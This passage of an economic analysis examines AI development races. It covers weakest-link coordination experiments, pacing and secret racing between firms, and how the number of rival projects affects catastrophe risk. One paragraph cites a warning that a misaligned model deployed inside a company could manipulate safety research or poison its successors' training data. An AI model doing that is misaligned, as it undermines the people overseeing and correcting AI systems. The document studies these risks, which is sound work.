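Hirshleifer thought that players in a weakest-link game would naturally settle on the best equilibrium, since all of them prefer it. He and Glenn Harrison later tested his theory in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*. They report that players who moved in turn behaved much as the theory predicts under the additive, weakest-link and best-shot rules, but players who submitted sealed choices at the same time got only part of the way to the theoretical ideal.

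Varian found that only the best equilibrium remains under the weakest-link rule when players move in turn. AI developers are probably somewhere between moving in turn and moving simultaneously. They can study each other's released products, but they see much less of the precautions behind systems still in development.

A well-known experiment by van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, shows how badly sealed choices can turn out. Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, describes the design. Groups of 14 to 16 undergraduates at Texas A&M University each chose an effort level from 1 to 7, without talking to one another. A student's payoff in each round was

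$0.60 + $0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − $0.10 × (own effort)

Each student earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and $0.70 if everyone chose 1. A student who chose 7 while someone else chose 1 earned $0.10. As in Polborn's model, any level is an equilibrium if everyone chooses it. But this game has no contest, so nobody gains by undercutting the others, and all the students want the group to reach 7.

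The students did not reach the best outcome. Their first choices varied widely, then fell quickly, and within ten rounds 72% had dropped to the lowest effort. The experimenters then made effort free, so that a high choice could not lose money. In the first round of this version 84% chose 7, and by the fifth 96% did. When the experimenters restored the cost, effort fell again, and within five rounds 84% were at the lowest level. The students could evidently see which outcome was best and had just achieved it together, but they still would not pay for high effort when one low choice could waste it.

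This caution is easy to understand. Suppose each of the other students will choose either 7 or 1. Choosing 1 guarantees $0.70, while choosing 7 brings $1.30 if all the others choose 7 and $0.10 if any of them does not. Choosing 7 pays more on average only if the chance that all the others will do the same is above 50%. A single partner therefore needs only to be more likely than not to choose 7, but with fifteen others choosing independently, each must be more than 95% likely to do so.

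Van Huyck and colleagues also had students play the game in pairs, with partners either staying together or changing every round. In *When and Why?*, a review of this and later experiments, Devetag and Ortmann (2006) report that the fixed pairs managed to reach the best outcome but the changing pairs did not. So playing in small groups was not enough, and it also mattered that students would meet the same partner again. Crawford thinks players in the fixed pairs were trying to influence what their partners would do later, which makes little sense with a partner they will never meet again.

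Devetag and Ortmann list several experiments, with the same payoffs and between 6 and 14 players, that reproduced the collapse in larger groups. Even so, they conclude that such failures are probably the exception, both in the laboratory and outside it. Players do better when the best outcome pays much more than the worst, when effort takes little from their earnings, and when a game has many rounds. In one set of two-player stag hunts, failure was common when the players could not communicate and disappeared when both could send messages. AI projects would have less to lose by trusting each other if restraint set them back only slightly.

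Riedl, Rohde and Strobel (2016), in *Efficient Coordination in Weakest-Link Games*, describe the earlier research more pessimistically, as showing an overwhelming inability to reach the best equilibrium, especially in larger groups. They found that even large groups reached full efficiency when players could choose whom to interact with. Riedl's working paper on these experiments attributes this success to exclusion. Players who contributed a lot shut out those who contributed little, and the excluded players learned to contribute more.

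Careful AI projects probably could not use exclusion in the same way. In the experiment, a group that excluded a low contributor no longer suffered from that person's low effort. AI developers could refuse to trade or share research with a reckless rival, which might change its behaviour, but they would still be exposed to any catastrophe it caused.

### When nobody knows where the danger begins

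The students in Texas knew exactly what each combination of efforts would pay. Carlsson, Ek and Lange (2024), in *One bad apple spoils the barrel?*, come closer to Polborn's model by hiding the threshold. They put university students in Vienna into groups of ten. Each student had 20 tokens and could contribute any number of them to a common project. Under the weakest-link rule, every member lost €15 unless all ten contributed at least the hidden threshold.

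In one version, the students knew that the threshold was 15. In another, they knew only that it was somewhere from 10 to 20, with each number equally likely. Before choosing, they could all make nonbinding announcements of how much they intended to contribute. Nine out of ten groups succeeded when they knew the threshold, but the average chance of success was 15% when they knew only the range. Narrowing the range to 14 to 16 raised it only to 46%.

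The average contribution was about the same whether or not the students knew the threshold. The difference came from a few low contributors. With the wide range, 17% of the students gave fewer than 15 tokens and 5% gave nothing. Under the weakest-link rule, nobody else could make up for them. If everyone had contributed 20 tokens, they would have eliminated the danger. This was an equilibrium, but no group could count on all ten members choosing it.

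The announcements helped a great deal. In a round without them, the success rate was 30% with the known threshold and 2% with the wide range. This is encouraging, because the promises were easy to make and could not be enforced. But these students had no reason to mislead each other. In Polborn's contest, a player would want its rivals to believe its promise of restraint, so that it could then set its own limits slightly looser than theirs.

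Carlsson and colleagues ran the same experiment with a threshold for the group's total contribution. Success averaged 60% when the students knew the threshold and 50% when they did not, a difference that could be due to chance. But earlier experiments by other researchers had also found a steep drop under this rule, from 80% to 7%. The evidence is therefore mixed on whether uncertainty does more harm under the weakest-link rule, although it did severe harm under that rule in the Vienna experiment.

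Rivals may also be unsure about each other. Barbieri and Malueg (2011), in *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*, analyse a weakest-link game in which each player knows only its own cost of contributing. It is always an equilibrium for everyone to contribute nothing. Even in the best equilibrium, players contribute less than they would like, because a rival with higher costs may contribute less and make part of their contribution useless. In one two-player case, the expected level of protection is 1/3, but it would be 1/2 if both players reported their costs truthfully and contributed the amount preferred by the player with the higher cost.

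In that model, honesty is an equilibrium if the players can report their exact costs before they choose, but not if they can say only whether conditions are favourable. Rival AI projects may be closer to the second case, since reporting their exact costs of restraint could reveal their technical position. They would also have a motive to lie that the model leaves out, because its players share a common goal and don't compete.

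### Two students and two states

Polborn finds that two rivals are the worst case, while in the laboratory fixed pairs did much better than large groups. Both can be right, because Polborn's result is about the lowest risk that the players can sustain, while the experiments show which of many sustainable outcomes people actually reach.

Suppose again that the prize is worth 0.1, that k is 3, and that AI without limits carries a 50% risk. In their best equilibrium, two rivals face a 6.7% risk and ten face 3.4%, so ten are safer. But if the two behave like a fixed pair of students and the ten behave like the large groups in Texas, the two still face 6.7% while the ten face 50%. Having more rivals lowers the risk much less than failing to coordinate raises it. With k = 30 the case for two rivals is weaker, because even their best equilibrium carries a 42% risk.

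Rivals in a race, though, probably would not behave like the fixed pairs, who had nothing to gain by beating each other. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a race game in which pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the game would end. Unsafe development immediately brought faster progress and more money, but it built up a risk for the player who chose it, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the version of the game.

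Participants were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so or when they were behind, and less likely when they were ahead. Their first-round choices also predicted their later ones. These patterns come from exploratory analyses. Each player's risk was private, so the experiment does not test any rule for combining risks, but it does suggest that both players can end up being reckless when there is something to win. A shared catastrophe might make them more careful, since an unsafe choice would endanger both. But under the weakest-link rule it could also make them less careful, because a player whose opponent was already unsafe could join in without adding to the danger.

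None of these experiments can show how likely two states are to restrain themselves. In a typical two-hour session in Texas, a student could earn only between $5.74 and $35.30. The prospect of national destruction might make people more careful than the prospect of losing a dollar does, and Devetag and Ortmann find that players coordinate better when success is worth more. But the prize would be larger too, and a government might regard defeat by a rival as nearly as bad as a catastrophe. Polborn's result depends on the ratio of prize to loss, so raising both in proportion would not make his players more careful.

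States also differ from the students in the Texas experiment. A state's choice results from arguments among officials, generals and companies, and a new government may reverse it. States can spy on each other, make threats and offer inducements, none of which the students could do. They may also disagree about the size of the danger, whereas the students all had the same payoff table.

The fixed pairs also had the advantage that if one partner chose a low effort, both lost only a little money and could do better in the next round. Rival AI developers can build trust this way only while they can survive their mistakes. They may learn something about each other from minor accidents or successive product releases, but they cannot use a catastrophe to correct their expectations.

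## When the danger comes from whoever is in front

The players in Polborn's model set their limits once, but real projects can watch one another and keep changing their speed. The weakest-link rule can also take a different form over time. If only the most capable AI in existence could cause a catastrophe, the leading project determines the risk for everyone, and the others add no danger until they overtake it.

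In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh study when two firms in a race of this kind would voluntarily slow down if they cared only about profit. They find that greater danger makes the firms more willing to slow down. Tan concludes nearly the opposite, that rivals will race however terrible the shared catastrophe would be. The two models differ mainly in whether one side's restraint gains any time.

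### Two firms and a moving safety line

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, each of two firms chooses a speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing), and its capability grows at that speed. Safety knowledge, which includes technical research and the readiness of institutions, advances at a constant speed g between 0 and 1, whatever the firms do. There is no danger while the leading firm's capability stays within the limit that safety knowledge can handle. Once the leader passes that limit, a disaster may happen at any moment, and in most of the paper's examples the danger grows as the leader moves farther past it. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Restraint here usually means *pacing*, or developing at speed g to stay exactly at the limit.

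If a leader that is over the line pauses, the danger starts to fall at once because safety knowledge is catching up. Some danger remains while the systems already built are still too advanced for the available safety knowledge, and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* counts this danger during a pause too. The leader can hold the frontier still only until the follower catches up. If its lead is 0.1 and the follower is racing, that takes 0.1 units of time, during which safety knowledge advances by 0.05 if g is ½. If the follower then races on, the frontier moves as before, only 0.1 units of time later. A leader acting alone therefore can't delay the frontier by more than its lead.

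A follower's pause does not directly lower the danger, because the danger depends on the leader. It can even do harm, because a leader that slows down to let its rival catch up gives up profit while it waits, and a slower follower makes waiting less attractive. In the model's cooperative equilibrium, the follower races until it catches up, and then both firms pace.

### Three regimes

Each firm's profit grows with its own capability at a rate α and shrinks with its rival's at a smaller rate β, so both firms earn more if they advance together.

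The measure of danger is the *hazard*, the rate at which disasters occur. In a race, the hazard usually rises as the firms get farther over the safety line. Fudenberg and Koh summarize this rising path with one number, the *effective hazard*, which is the constant hazard that would make a race starting on the safety line worth as much to the firms as the rising one does.

They then find two cut-offs, the lower of which is (1 − g)(α − β). If two level firms race instead of pacing, each moves faster by 1 − g. Its own extra speed adds α(1 − g) to its profit growth, and its rival's extra speed subtracts β(1 − g). When the effective hazard is below this cut-off, which is the difference between those two amounts, both firms earn more by racing together than by pacing together.

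The upper cut-off, (1 − g)α, applies to a leader whose rival will race whatever the leader does. Whether or not the leader races, it loses the same amount from the rival's progress, so it compares the hazard with the full gain from its own extra speed.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = ½, the cut-offs are 0.5 and 1.0.

| Effective hazard | Regime | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing only | Racing together pays both firms more than pacing together |
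| 0.5 to 1.0 | Racing or pacing | Pacing pays if the rival will pace too, but racing is the best reply to a rival that always races |
| Above 1.0 | Pacing only | Even against a rival that always races, a leader on the safety line gains by pacing for a while |

The middle regime resembles the stag hunt of the weakest-link example. The lowest regime has no counterpart there, because two projects that raced together in that example won nothing. In that regime, both firms prefer to race, even though a race that never ends eventually makes disaster certain, because they discount distant profits and count only their own lost profits. The firms see no conflict of interest with each other, but a public that fears for its life would see one with the firms. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would be more willing to pace if they also counted the harm to society.

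In the "pacing only" case, perpetual racing is no longer an equilibrium strategy and pacing still is, but the pacing strategy does not lead to safety from every starting point. If safety knowledge is far behind when the game begins, a leader following this strategy races forever, because it would have to give up too much growth and face too much danger while it waited. If it is less far behind, the leader may race a little farther before it pauses.

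Pacing becomes easier to sustain as the hazard rises, as safety knowledge advances faster, and as the firms grow more patient. Patience matters because the worst danger comes late in a race. If the hazard is a constant 0.9 anywhere over the line, raising g from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers the upper cut-off from 1.0 to 0.8, so the racing equilibrium disappears. If the hazard instead starts at zero and rises steadily, faster safety work also makes the race itself less dangerous, which weakens the case for pacing. The racing equilibrium can then persist even when safety knowledge advances almost as fast as AI.

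### What a slowdown is worth

Fudenberg and Koh illustrate the middle regime with a steadily rising hazard whose effective value is 0.9. Both firms discount the future at a rate of 3. The leader starts on the safety line, 0.1 ahead of its rival, and considers pacing until the follower catches up, which takes 0.2 units of time.

If both projects race from the start, the leader's expected future profit is 0.3448 times its initial profit per unit of time. If the leader slows down until its rival catches up and the race then resumes, the figure is 0.3396. Slowing down gives the leader a short period of safety, but the lead it gives up is worth slightly more.

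If both firms keep pacing after they draw level, the same slowdown is worth 0.370. The leader's first move is the same in both cases, so whether it is worthwhile depends entirely on what the rival does later.

The leader does not need much trust in its rival to slow down. It loses about 0.005 by slowing down if the rival is a committed racer, and gains about 0.025 if the rival will then pace. So it should slow down if it sees more than about a 17% chance that the rival will pace. In the weakest-link example, a project restrained itself only if it thought its rival was more than 60% likely to do the same. Part of the difference comes from the numbers, which are only illustrative in both cases. But a leader on the safety line also benefits somewhat whatever its rival does, because the danger is lower while it waits.

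Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that respond to everything that has happened so far. Each firm might pace for as long as the other does, and race forever once either stops. In the middle regime this threat is credible, because racing is the best reply to a rival that will race forever. But pacing may not be the best such arrangement for the firms. If they are patient enough, they can sometimes earn more by taking turns at risky development, though people outside the two firms have no reason to want this.

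### Progress that rivals cannot see

A threat to race after any departure works only if the other firm notices the departure in time. In an extension of the model, a firm keeps a new system internal for a fixed lag before deploying it. The system earns profits, creates danger and becomes visible to the rival only when the firm deploys it.

A firm that secretly races while its rival paces pulls ahead by 1 − g units of capability per unit of time. If the rival takes time L to find out, the lead grows to L(1 − g). The rival can then race too, but it can never close the gap, so the cheating firm keeps its lead until a disaster occurs.

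With a constant hazard of 0.9 and the other numbers as before, mutual pacing is worth 0.4 to each firm. Secret racing is worth only 0.345 if the rival notices at once, and 0.38 if it notices after a lag of 0.3. With a lag of 1 it is worth 0.41, so cheating is the better choice. Mutual pacing breaks down if a firm can hide its progress for longer than about 0.61 units of time, a little more than half the 1.1 units that a race lasts on average before disaster at this hazard. If the hazard is above the upper cut-off, pacing holds at any lag, and if it is below the lower one, pacing fails even with a very short lag.

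The lag is hard to estimate for real companies. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) notes that OpenAI spent six months on safety work and testing before it released GPT-4. Twenty of the researchers interviewed gave a clear view on what companies would do with models capable of AI research. Half expected companies to keep them internal, and 20% expected public deployment. One interviewee predicted that companies would sell cheaper, weaker versions and keep the full model for themselves. In that case, a rival could study every product release and still misjudge how far ahead the company was. Others expected commercial pressure, leaks and boasting to reveal companies' progress.

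Hidden systems may also be dangerous before anyone deploys them, a possibility the extension rules out. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) warn in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that a misaligned model working inside a company could manipulate safety research or poison its successors' training data. If so, the danger depends on a capability that outsiders cannot see, and neither firm can be sure which of them is in front.

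Existing rules give outsiders only a partial view of how developers use AI internally. Charnock and colleagues report that California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI, requires developers to manage catastrophic risk from internal use and to send regulators quarterly summaries. A European code of practice asks developers to describe how they use each model, including to build other models. Neither specifies what developers should disclose about internal deployments. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) adds that the line between exempt research and regulated deployment is so unclear that a system in daily internal use could escape the rules.

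In the model, a confidential report to a regulator would not be enough to sustain pacing, because the rival itself has to learn of a sprint. Fudenberg and Koh suggest placing an evaluator, such as the research organisation METR, inside each firm to track its internal progress. The evaluator could keep technical details secret, but it would have to tell the other firm whether the pace was holding.

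Charnock and colleagues worry that if a company publicly disclosed a large shift of computing power to internal use, its rivals might feel compelled to accelerate. They would share such details only with regulators and trusted third parties. Their worry is reasonable if the companies are already racing. But if the companies are pacing, the prospect of that reaction deters them from making the shift.

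It can be just as hard to see that a rival has stopped. An earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), studies firms that can stop developing only permanently. The danger again depends on the leader's capability. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither goes past the point at which it would stop if its rival's capability were frozen at the same level. The first to stop can count on the other to follow. But if firms learn of a stop only after a delay, the first to stop falls behind while its rival continues to endanger them both. If the delay is long enough, there is an equilibrium in which neither ever stops.

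A modest improvement in monitoring could make matters worse before further improvement helps. Suppose each firm is moderately confident that its rival is rational, but fears it may be the kind that never stops. If a stop takes a long time to become visible, each firm loses a lot by waiting to see one, so both may stop immediately. If a stop becomes visible somewhat sooner, each may prefer to wait for proof that the other has stopped first, so neither stops immediately. With very fast detection, an immediate stop becomes possible again.

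### Why a larger disaster does not deter Tan's rivals

Tan's model is about the last step of a race to artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do all human cognitive work. Two states are ready to deploy, and the first to do so takes the whole prize if its system is safe. If the system is unsafe, both suffer the same loss. Their payoffs are:

- First to deploy: πV − (1 − π)D − I
- The other: −(1 − π)D

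Here π is the probability that the system is safe, V is the value of the prize, D is each side's loss in a catastrophe, and I is the cost of deploying. The term (1 − π)D appears in both lines, so subtracting the second from the first leaves πV − I. A state therefore prefers being first to being second whenever the expected prize exceeds the cost of deploying.

Suppose the system is 80% likely to be safe. Deploying it lowers a state's payoff by 10, and a catastrophe lowers each side's payoff by 100. If the first to deploy wins a prize of 25 when the system is safe, it can expect 20 − 20 − 10 = −10, and the other can expect −20. Each state therefore tries to deploy before its rival, because it expects to lose less by going first.

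| Loss from a catastrophe | Being first beats being second if the prize exceeds | Deploying brings an expected gain if the prize exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12.5 | 37.5 |
| 200 | 12.5 | 62.5 |
| 1,000 | 12.5 | 262.5 |

Tan calls the range between the last two columns the "suicide region". In this range, rational states deploy at an expected loss because they fear coming second. A worse catastrophe widens the region because it raises the prize needed to justify the danger but doesn't change the incentive to go first.

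The algebra is right, but it depends on using the same π in both lines. This assumes that when a state holds back, its rival deploys at the same moment, with a system just as likely to fail. Holding back then changes who wins but not the chance of catastrophe. In the terms of the two-project game, each state's marginal risk is zero.

A small change to this assumption makes the size of the loss matter again. Tan assumes that safety improves with research time, so any delay should make the system safer. Suppose a state that holds back delays the first deployment just long enough to raise the probability of safety from 80% to 82%. With a loss of 100, the state can expect −18 from waiting and −10 from deploying first, so it deploys. With a loss of 1,000, it can expect −180 from waiting and −190 from deploying, so it waits. With a loss that large, even one percentage point of extra safety would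 offset the advantage of going first. Tan leaves valuing the option to wait to future research, although the argument depends on that value.

The model's comparison also leaves out the case in which neither state deploys. Tan treats an expected payoff of zero as the point where deployment becomes worthwhile, so zero is a natural value for both holding back. With a prize of 25 and a loss of 100, a state that trusts its rival to wait would also wait, since waiting gives 0 and deploying gives −10. If both rush to deploy and each is first half the time, they average −15, which is better than the −20 from being left behind. This part of the suicide region is therefore another stag hunt. A state should wait if it thinks its rival is less than 67% likely to deploy. As in the weakest-link example, a larger disaster raises this threshold, to 97% for a loss of 1,000.

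Tan's comparison with nuclear weapons rests on the same point. In a nuclear standoff, a state that does not strike can expect peace to continue, so the damage from war counts only against striking. Tan's threshold for a first strike uses the same formula as the last column of the table. An AI race differs because Tan assumes that if one side holds back, the other goes ahead, so the argument applies only to a race already under way. Tan cites a 2025 RAND Corporation model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon that starts before the race, in which a large enough catastrophe can make mutual restraint stable.

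If a state thinks its own system is safer than its rival's, the losses no longer cancel, even without a delay. Suppose it gives its own system an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's 75%. A possible loss of 1,000 then adds 50 to the expected gain from deploying first, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". A larger possible loss makes the state more eager to deploy, since it believes it is protecting the world from a careless competitor. It would make a state that thinks its rival is more careful less eager to deploy, though few developers seem to think that of their rivals.

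Tan proposes penalizing only the first state to deploy, or reducing the advantage of going first. For the penalty, a state could post a deposit that it would forfeit if it deployed a system without independent safety certification. In the example with a loss of 100, a deposit of 200 would raise the prize needed to tempt a state from 12.5 to 62.5, the level at which the expected benefits of deployment cover both sides' expected losses. Guaranteeing the second state 40% of the prize would have the same effect. Tan concedes that nobody could post a deposit worth twice the loss from global ruin, and thinks deposits would be more useful for disasters that people would survive.

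### Where the two models part

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader can lower the danger by slowing down because it has a lead, so nobody else moves the frontier while it waits. When two firms are exactly level and one is committed to racing, the other can't lower the danger by pausing. The racer takes the lead at once, and the danger develops just as it would have without the pause. Tan's rivals are always in this position, because both are ready to deploy and neither can gain any time by holding back.

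Tan seems to accept that a lead would change this. If monitoring shows that a rival will be unable to deploy for a long time, the front-runner can stop worrying about coming second and weigh the prize against the full danger. But Tan adds that a lagging state that sees its rival close to the finish may rush out an unsafe system. So in this model, better information reduces the pressure to rush early in a race but may increase it near the end. Fudenberg and Koh's firms have no finish to rush for, because profits keep growing with capability.

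The firms can also respond to each other, whereas Tan's game ends when one state deploys. Even firms that are level can pace together in the middle regime, as long as each expects the other to race once either stops. Polborn has also built a model with Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and Wioletta Dziuda in which firms may race at an expected loss because others would race anyway. But they find that if one firm can convincingly commit to slowing down, its rivals should slow down too, as UChicago News reports in *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. So one firm's restraint can have a large effect even when firms would otherwise race at an expected loss, provided the others can observe and believe it.

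Company leaders' statements give little evidence for one model over another. Asked at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 whether he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would. Dario Amodei agreed, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's middle regime would want such a pause, and so would states in Tan's suicide region, because waiting together is better for both than rushing to deploy.

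An accident that people survived might be more informative. Tan predicts that it would barely slow the race unless it led to new liability or prize-sharing rules, because a higher estimate of the loss cancels out just as a lower one does. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, an accident that raised the firms' estimate of the hazard could push them past a cut-off and make pacing possible, or even end the racing equilibrium. Tan points out that the United States and China accelerated in 2024 and 2025 while experts were warning of extinction. That fits the cancellation argument, but it also fits Fudenberg and Koh's model if decision-makers thought the danger too small to justify slowing down, or expected their rivals to race regardless.

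## When each project adds its own risk

In Polborn's contest the danger comes from the most reckless player, and in Fudenberg and Koh's race it comes from the leader. Under the additive rule, every racing project can cause a catastrophe through its own mistakes, so the number of projects also matters. Restraint here means that a project leaves the race and builds no advanced AI, which removes all the danger it adds.

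### From two projects to five

Suppose that each of n projects has the same probability q of causing a catastrophe, and that one project's failure makes the others no more and no less likely to fail. Each avoids catastrophe with probability 1 − q, so all n avoid it with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. The total risk is therefore

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

When q is 10%, two projects create the 19% risk of the earlier example, and five create a risk of 41%.

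Now suppose one project withdraws while k others keep racing. Its withdrawal prevents a catastrophe only if it would have failed, which has probability q, and none of the others would have, which has probability (1 − q)ᵏ. So the withdrawal lowers the total risk by

q(1 − q)ᵏ

When one of five projects withdraws, k is 4 and the total risk falls by 6.6 percentage points. If every project is five times as dangerous, with a q of 50%, the total risk is 97% and one withdrawal reduces it by only 3.1 points, because the other four projects still have a 94% chance of causing a catastrophe between them.

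If the projects withdraw one after another, each withdrawal removes more than the one before.

| Withdrawal | Others still racing | Points removed if q is 10% | Points removed if q is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 6.6 | 3.1 |
| Second | 3 | 7.3 | 6.3 |
| Third | 2 | 8.1 | 12.5 |
| Fourth | 1 | 9.0 | 25 |
| Fifth | 0 | 10 | 50 |
| All five | | 41 | 97 |

When projects are very dangerous, the last of the five to withdraw removes sixteen times as much risk as the first. An agreement that binds all five to withdraw therefore removes far more than five times as much risk as one project can by withdrawing alone.

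Raising q can make a lone withdrawal more useful, because the withdrawing project is more dangerous too. With five projects, the first withdrawal removes the most risk, 8.2 percentage points, when q is 20%. Holding the withdrawing project's own risk at 10% isolates the effect of the other four. Its withdrawal then removes 6.6 points if the others each have a 10% risk, but only 0.6 points if they each have a 50% risk.

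Adding a project can change which game the projects are playing. Suppose, as in the two-project example, that a catastrophe lowers each project's payoff by 100 and withdrawing lowers it by 6. When q is 10%, withdrawing reduces a project's expected loss from catastrophe by 6.6 even if four others are racing, so all five withdraw without having to trust each other. With a sixth project, the reduction is only 5.9 if the other five race, and the game changes from harmony to a stag hunt.

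When q is 50%, five projects are already in a stag hunt, but one of them can end the race by withdrawing. The first to withdraw gives up 6 for a benefit of 3.1. Each of the remaining four then has only three racing rivals, so its benefit from withdrawing rises to 6.3, which exceeds the 6 it gives up, and it withdraws too. Kunreuther and Heal discuss this kind of tipping among firms deciding whether to pay for security. In AI, the first project to withdraw would probably give up much more than 6, because it would leave the whole market to its rivals.

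The number of rivals matters so much because one failure harms everybody. In Kunreuther and Heal's airline example, the number hardly matters, because a dangerous bag can destroy only one plane, and with more airlines it is less likely to reach any particular one. Screening is worth 80 to an airline whose only rival does not screen, and about 82 if nine rivals do not. But on a computer network, an intruder who breaks into one machine can often reach all the rest. With the same probabilities and loss, securing a machine is worth 80 if one other machine is unprotected, but only 13 if nine are. The value falls towards zero as the number of unprotected machines grows.

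An AI catastrophe that harms all the rivals is like the network. A smaller accident might be more like a fire in an apartment building, which Kunreuther and Heal say usually damages only the nearest floors. The number of distant neighbours then matters less.

The analysis so far assumes that the other projects keep racing at the same speed. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* models how they respond when one laboratory does slightly less research. With two laboratories, the rival also slows down. With three, the rivals slow down only if the prize for leadership is worth more than three times what each laboratory's business is worth without it. With five, the prize must be worth more than fifteen times as much, and if it is worth less, the rivals speed up. So in a crowded field, a little restraint by one laboratory may achieve even less than the formula suggests.

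### Failures with a common cause

Projects may also fail for the same reason, such as using the same flawed training method or holding the same false belief about how their systems will behave. A commenter on the LessWrong post *ai and the probability of conflict* describes a race in which everyone dies very quickly because all the developers are wrongly optimistic about running ever more capable AI. The commenter thinks the race is deadly because developers ignore the warning signs or patch them out.

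If the projects would all fail or all succeed together, the total risk stays at q no matter how many there are, so one project's withdrawal wouldn't reduce it, just as it wouldn't under the weakest-link rule.

The rule also works for projects with different risks. Suppose one project has a 10% risk, four have a 5% risk each, and the riskiest fails whenever any of the others does. The total risk is then 10%. It stays at 10% if one of the safer projects withdraws, but falls to 5% if the riskiest does.

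For the cases in between, let s be the chance that all the projects stand or fall together, and 1 − s the chance that their failures are independent. Averaging the two cases gives

Total risk = s × q + (1 − s) × [1 − (1 − q)ⁿ]

Removed by one withdrawal = (1 − s) × q(1 − q)ᵏ

If the risk is half shared (s = ½), five projects, each with a q of 10%, create a total risk of about 25%. If one withdraws, the total falls by 3.3 percentage points.

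| How the five projects' failures are related | Total risk | Points removed by one withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| They never coincide | 50% | 10 |
| Independent | 41% | 6.6 |
| Half shared | 25% | 3.3 |
| Fully shared | 10% | 0 |

In the top row the risks literally add up, so independent failures are not the worst case.

For a given q, shared flaws lower the total risk, but they also weaken each project's reason to withdraw. If a project loses 6 by withdrawing, one facing four independent rivals will withdraw, so five independent projects would all withdraw and leave no risk. With half-shared flaws, a project facing four rivals does not withdraw, so all five could go on racing at a total risk of 25%, even though they would benefit from withdrawing together.

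Failures can be related even if the projects have no method or flaw in common, because nobody knows how hard it is to make advanced AI safe. Suppose there is a 50% chance that it is easy and no project will fail, and a 50% chance that it is hard and each project has an independent 20% chance of failing. Each project's risk is still 10% on average. But the chance that at least one of five projects fails is 34%, compared with 41% if their failures were unrelated, and if one project withdraws, that chance falls by 4.1 percentage points instead of 6.6. Conitzer's flammable house is the extreme case, in which either every attempt ends in disaster or none does.

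### How the number of rivals changes their behaviour

If each project's risk stayed at 10%, reducing five independent projects to two would lower the total risk from 41% to 19%, and reducing them to one would lower it to 10%. But each project's risk may not stay at 10%, because a project with fewer rivals may behave differently.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* isolates this effect by assuming that extra laboratories add no danger at a given level of research. Each of n laboratories creates 1/n of the hazard that a single laboratory would. Any increase in risk then comes from the laboratories racing harder.

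| Laboratories | Computing power spent on making AI more capable | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 53% |
| 3 | 50% | 75% |
| 4 or 5 | 95% | 81% |

Both of the paper's reasons for racing grow stronger as laboratories join, because each laboratory bears a smaller share of the danger it creates and has more competitors to take the prize from. The risk levels off at four laboratories only because the model reserves 5% of computing power for safety, which leaves them no more to put into racing.

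If each laboratory instead adds its own fixed risk, as in the five-project example, the result is less clear. Research can fall as more laboratories join, because competitive pressure is strongest with three. Total risk still rises with each added laboratory in the cases the paper calculates, which range from one to five laboratories.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, hold the industry's total resources fixed, so each firm has a smaller share when there are more firms. Each firm splits its share between speed, which improves its chance of reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI) first, and safety, which lowers the chance that its AGI brings doom but delays the AGI. They find that with more firms, a larger share of the total goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to bring doom.

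They also find that a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI only when the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, the firms are racing for AGI when it has a negative expected value even for the winner.

A much simpler model than theirs shows how this can happen. Several equal firms each spend a share a of their resources on speed. A firm's chance of finishing first is its a divided by the sum of all the firms' shares. If it finishes first, its AGI causes doom with probability 0.3 × √a, in which case every firm loses 30. If the AGI is safe, the winner gains 10 and the others get nothing. In equilibrium, the firms choose as follows.

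| Firms | Share spent on speed | Probability of doom | Expected value of finishing first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 44% | 20% | +2.0 |
| 3 | 69% | 25% | 0 |
| 4 | 83% | 27% | −0.9 |
| 5 | 91% | 29% | −1.4 |

The critical number in this example is three. With five firms, the winner can expect to lose 1.4, so each firm would prefer that nobody built AGI. But no firm can prevent that by dropping out. If one leaves and the others carry on as before, another firm finishes first with an equally dangerous system. The firm that left then expects to lose 8.6. If it stays, it expects to lose 7.1, because it keeps a one-in-five chance of the prize. The danger is the same either way, which is Tan's cancellation effect again.

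Polborn's weakest-link model leads to the opposite conclusion, that two rivals are the worst case. In that model, a player that makes its limits looser than everyone else's endangers itself whether or not it wins. In the simpler model above, a firm's carelessness does harm only if that firm finishes first, which it is unlikely to do against many rivals.

In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on the danger reverses at the critical number of firms. When there are few firms, extra resources can make development safer because the firms spend some of them on safety, according to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work. In that case, a tax or limit on computing power could increase the danger. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting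 those that remain.

The economists also think adding a public project could help if it puts safety ahead of speed. It could develop AGI more safely and encourage private firms to be more cautious. In the five-project arithmetic, a new project can only add risk, because the others don't change their behavior in response.

### One Western project or several

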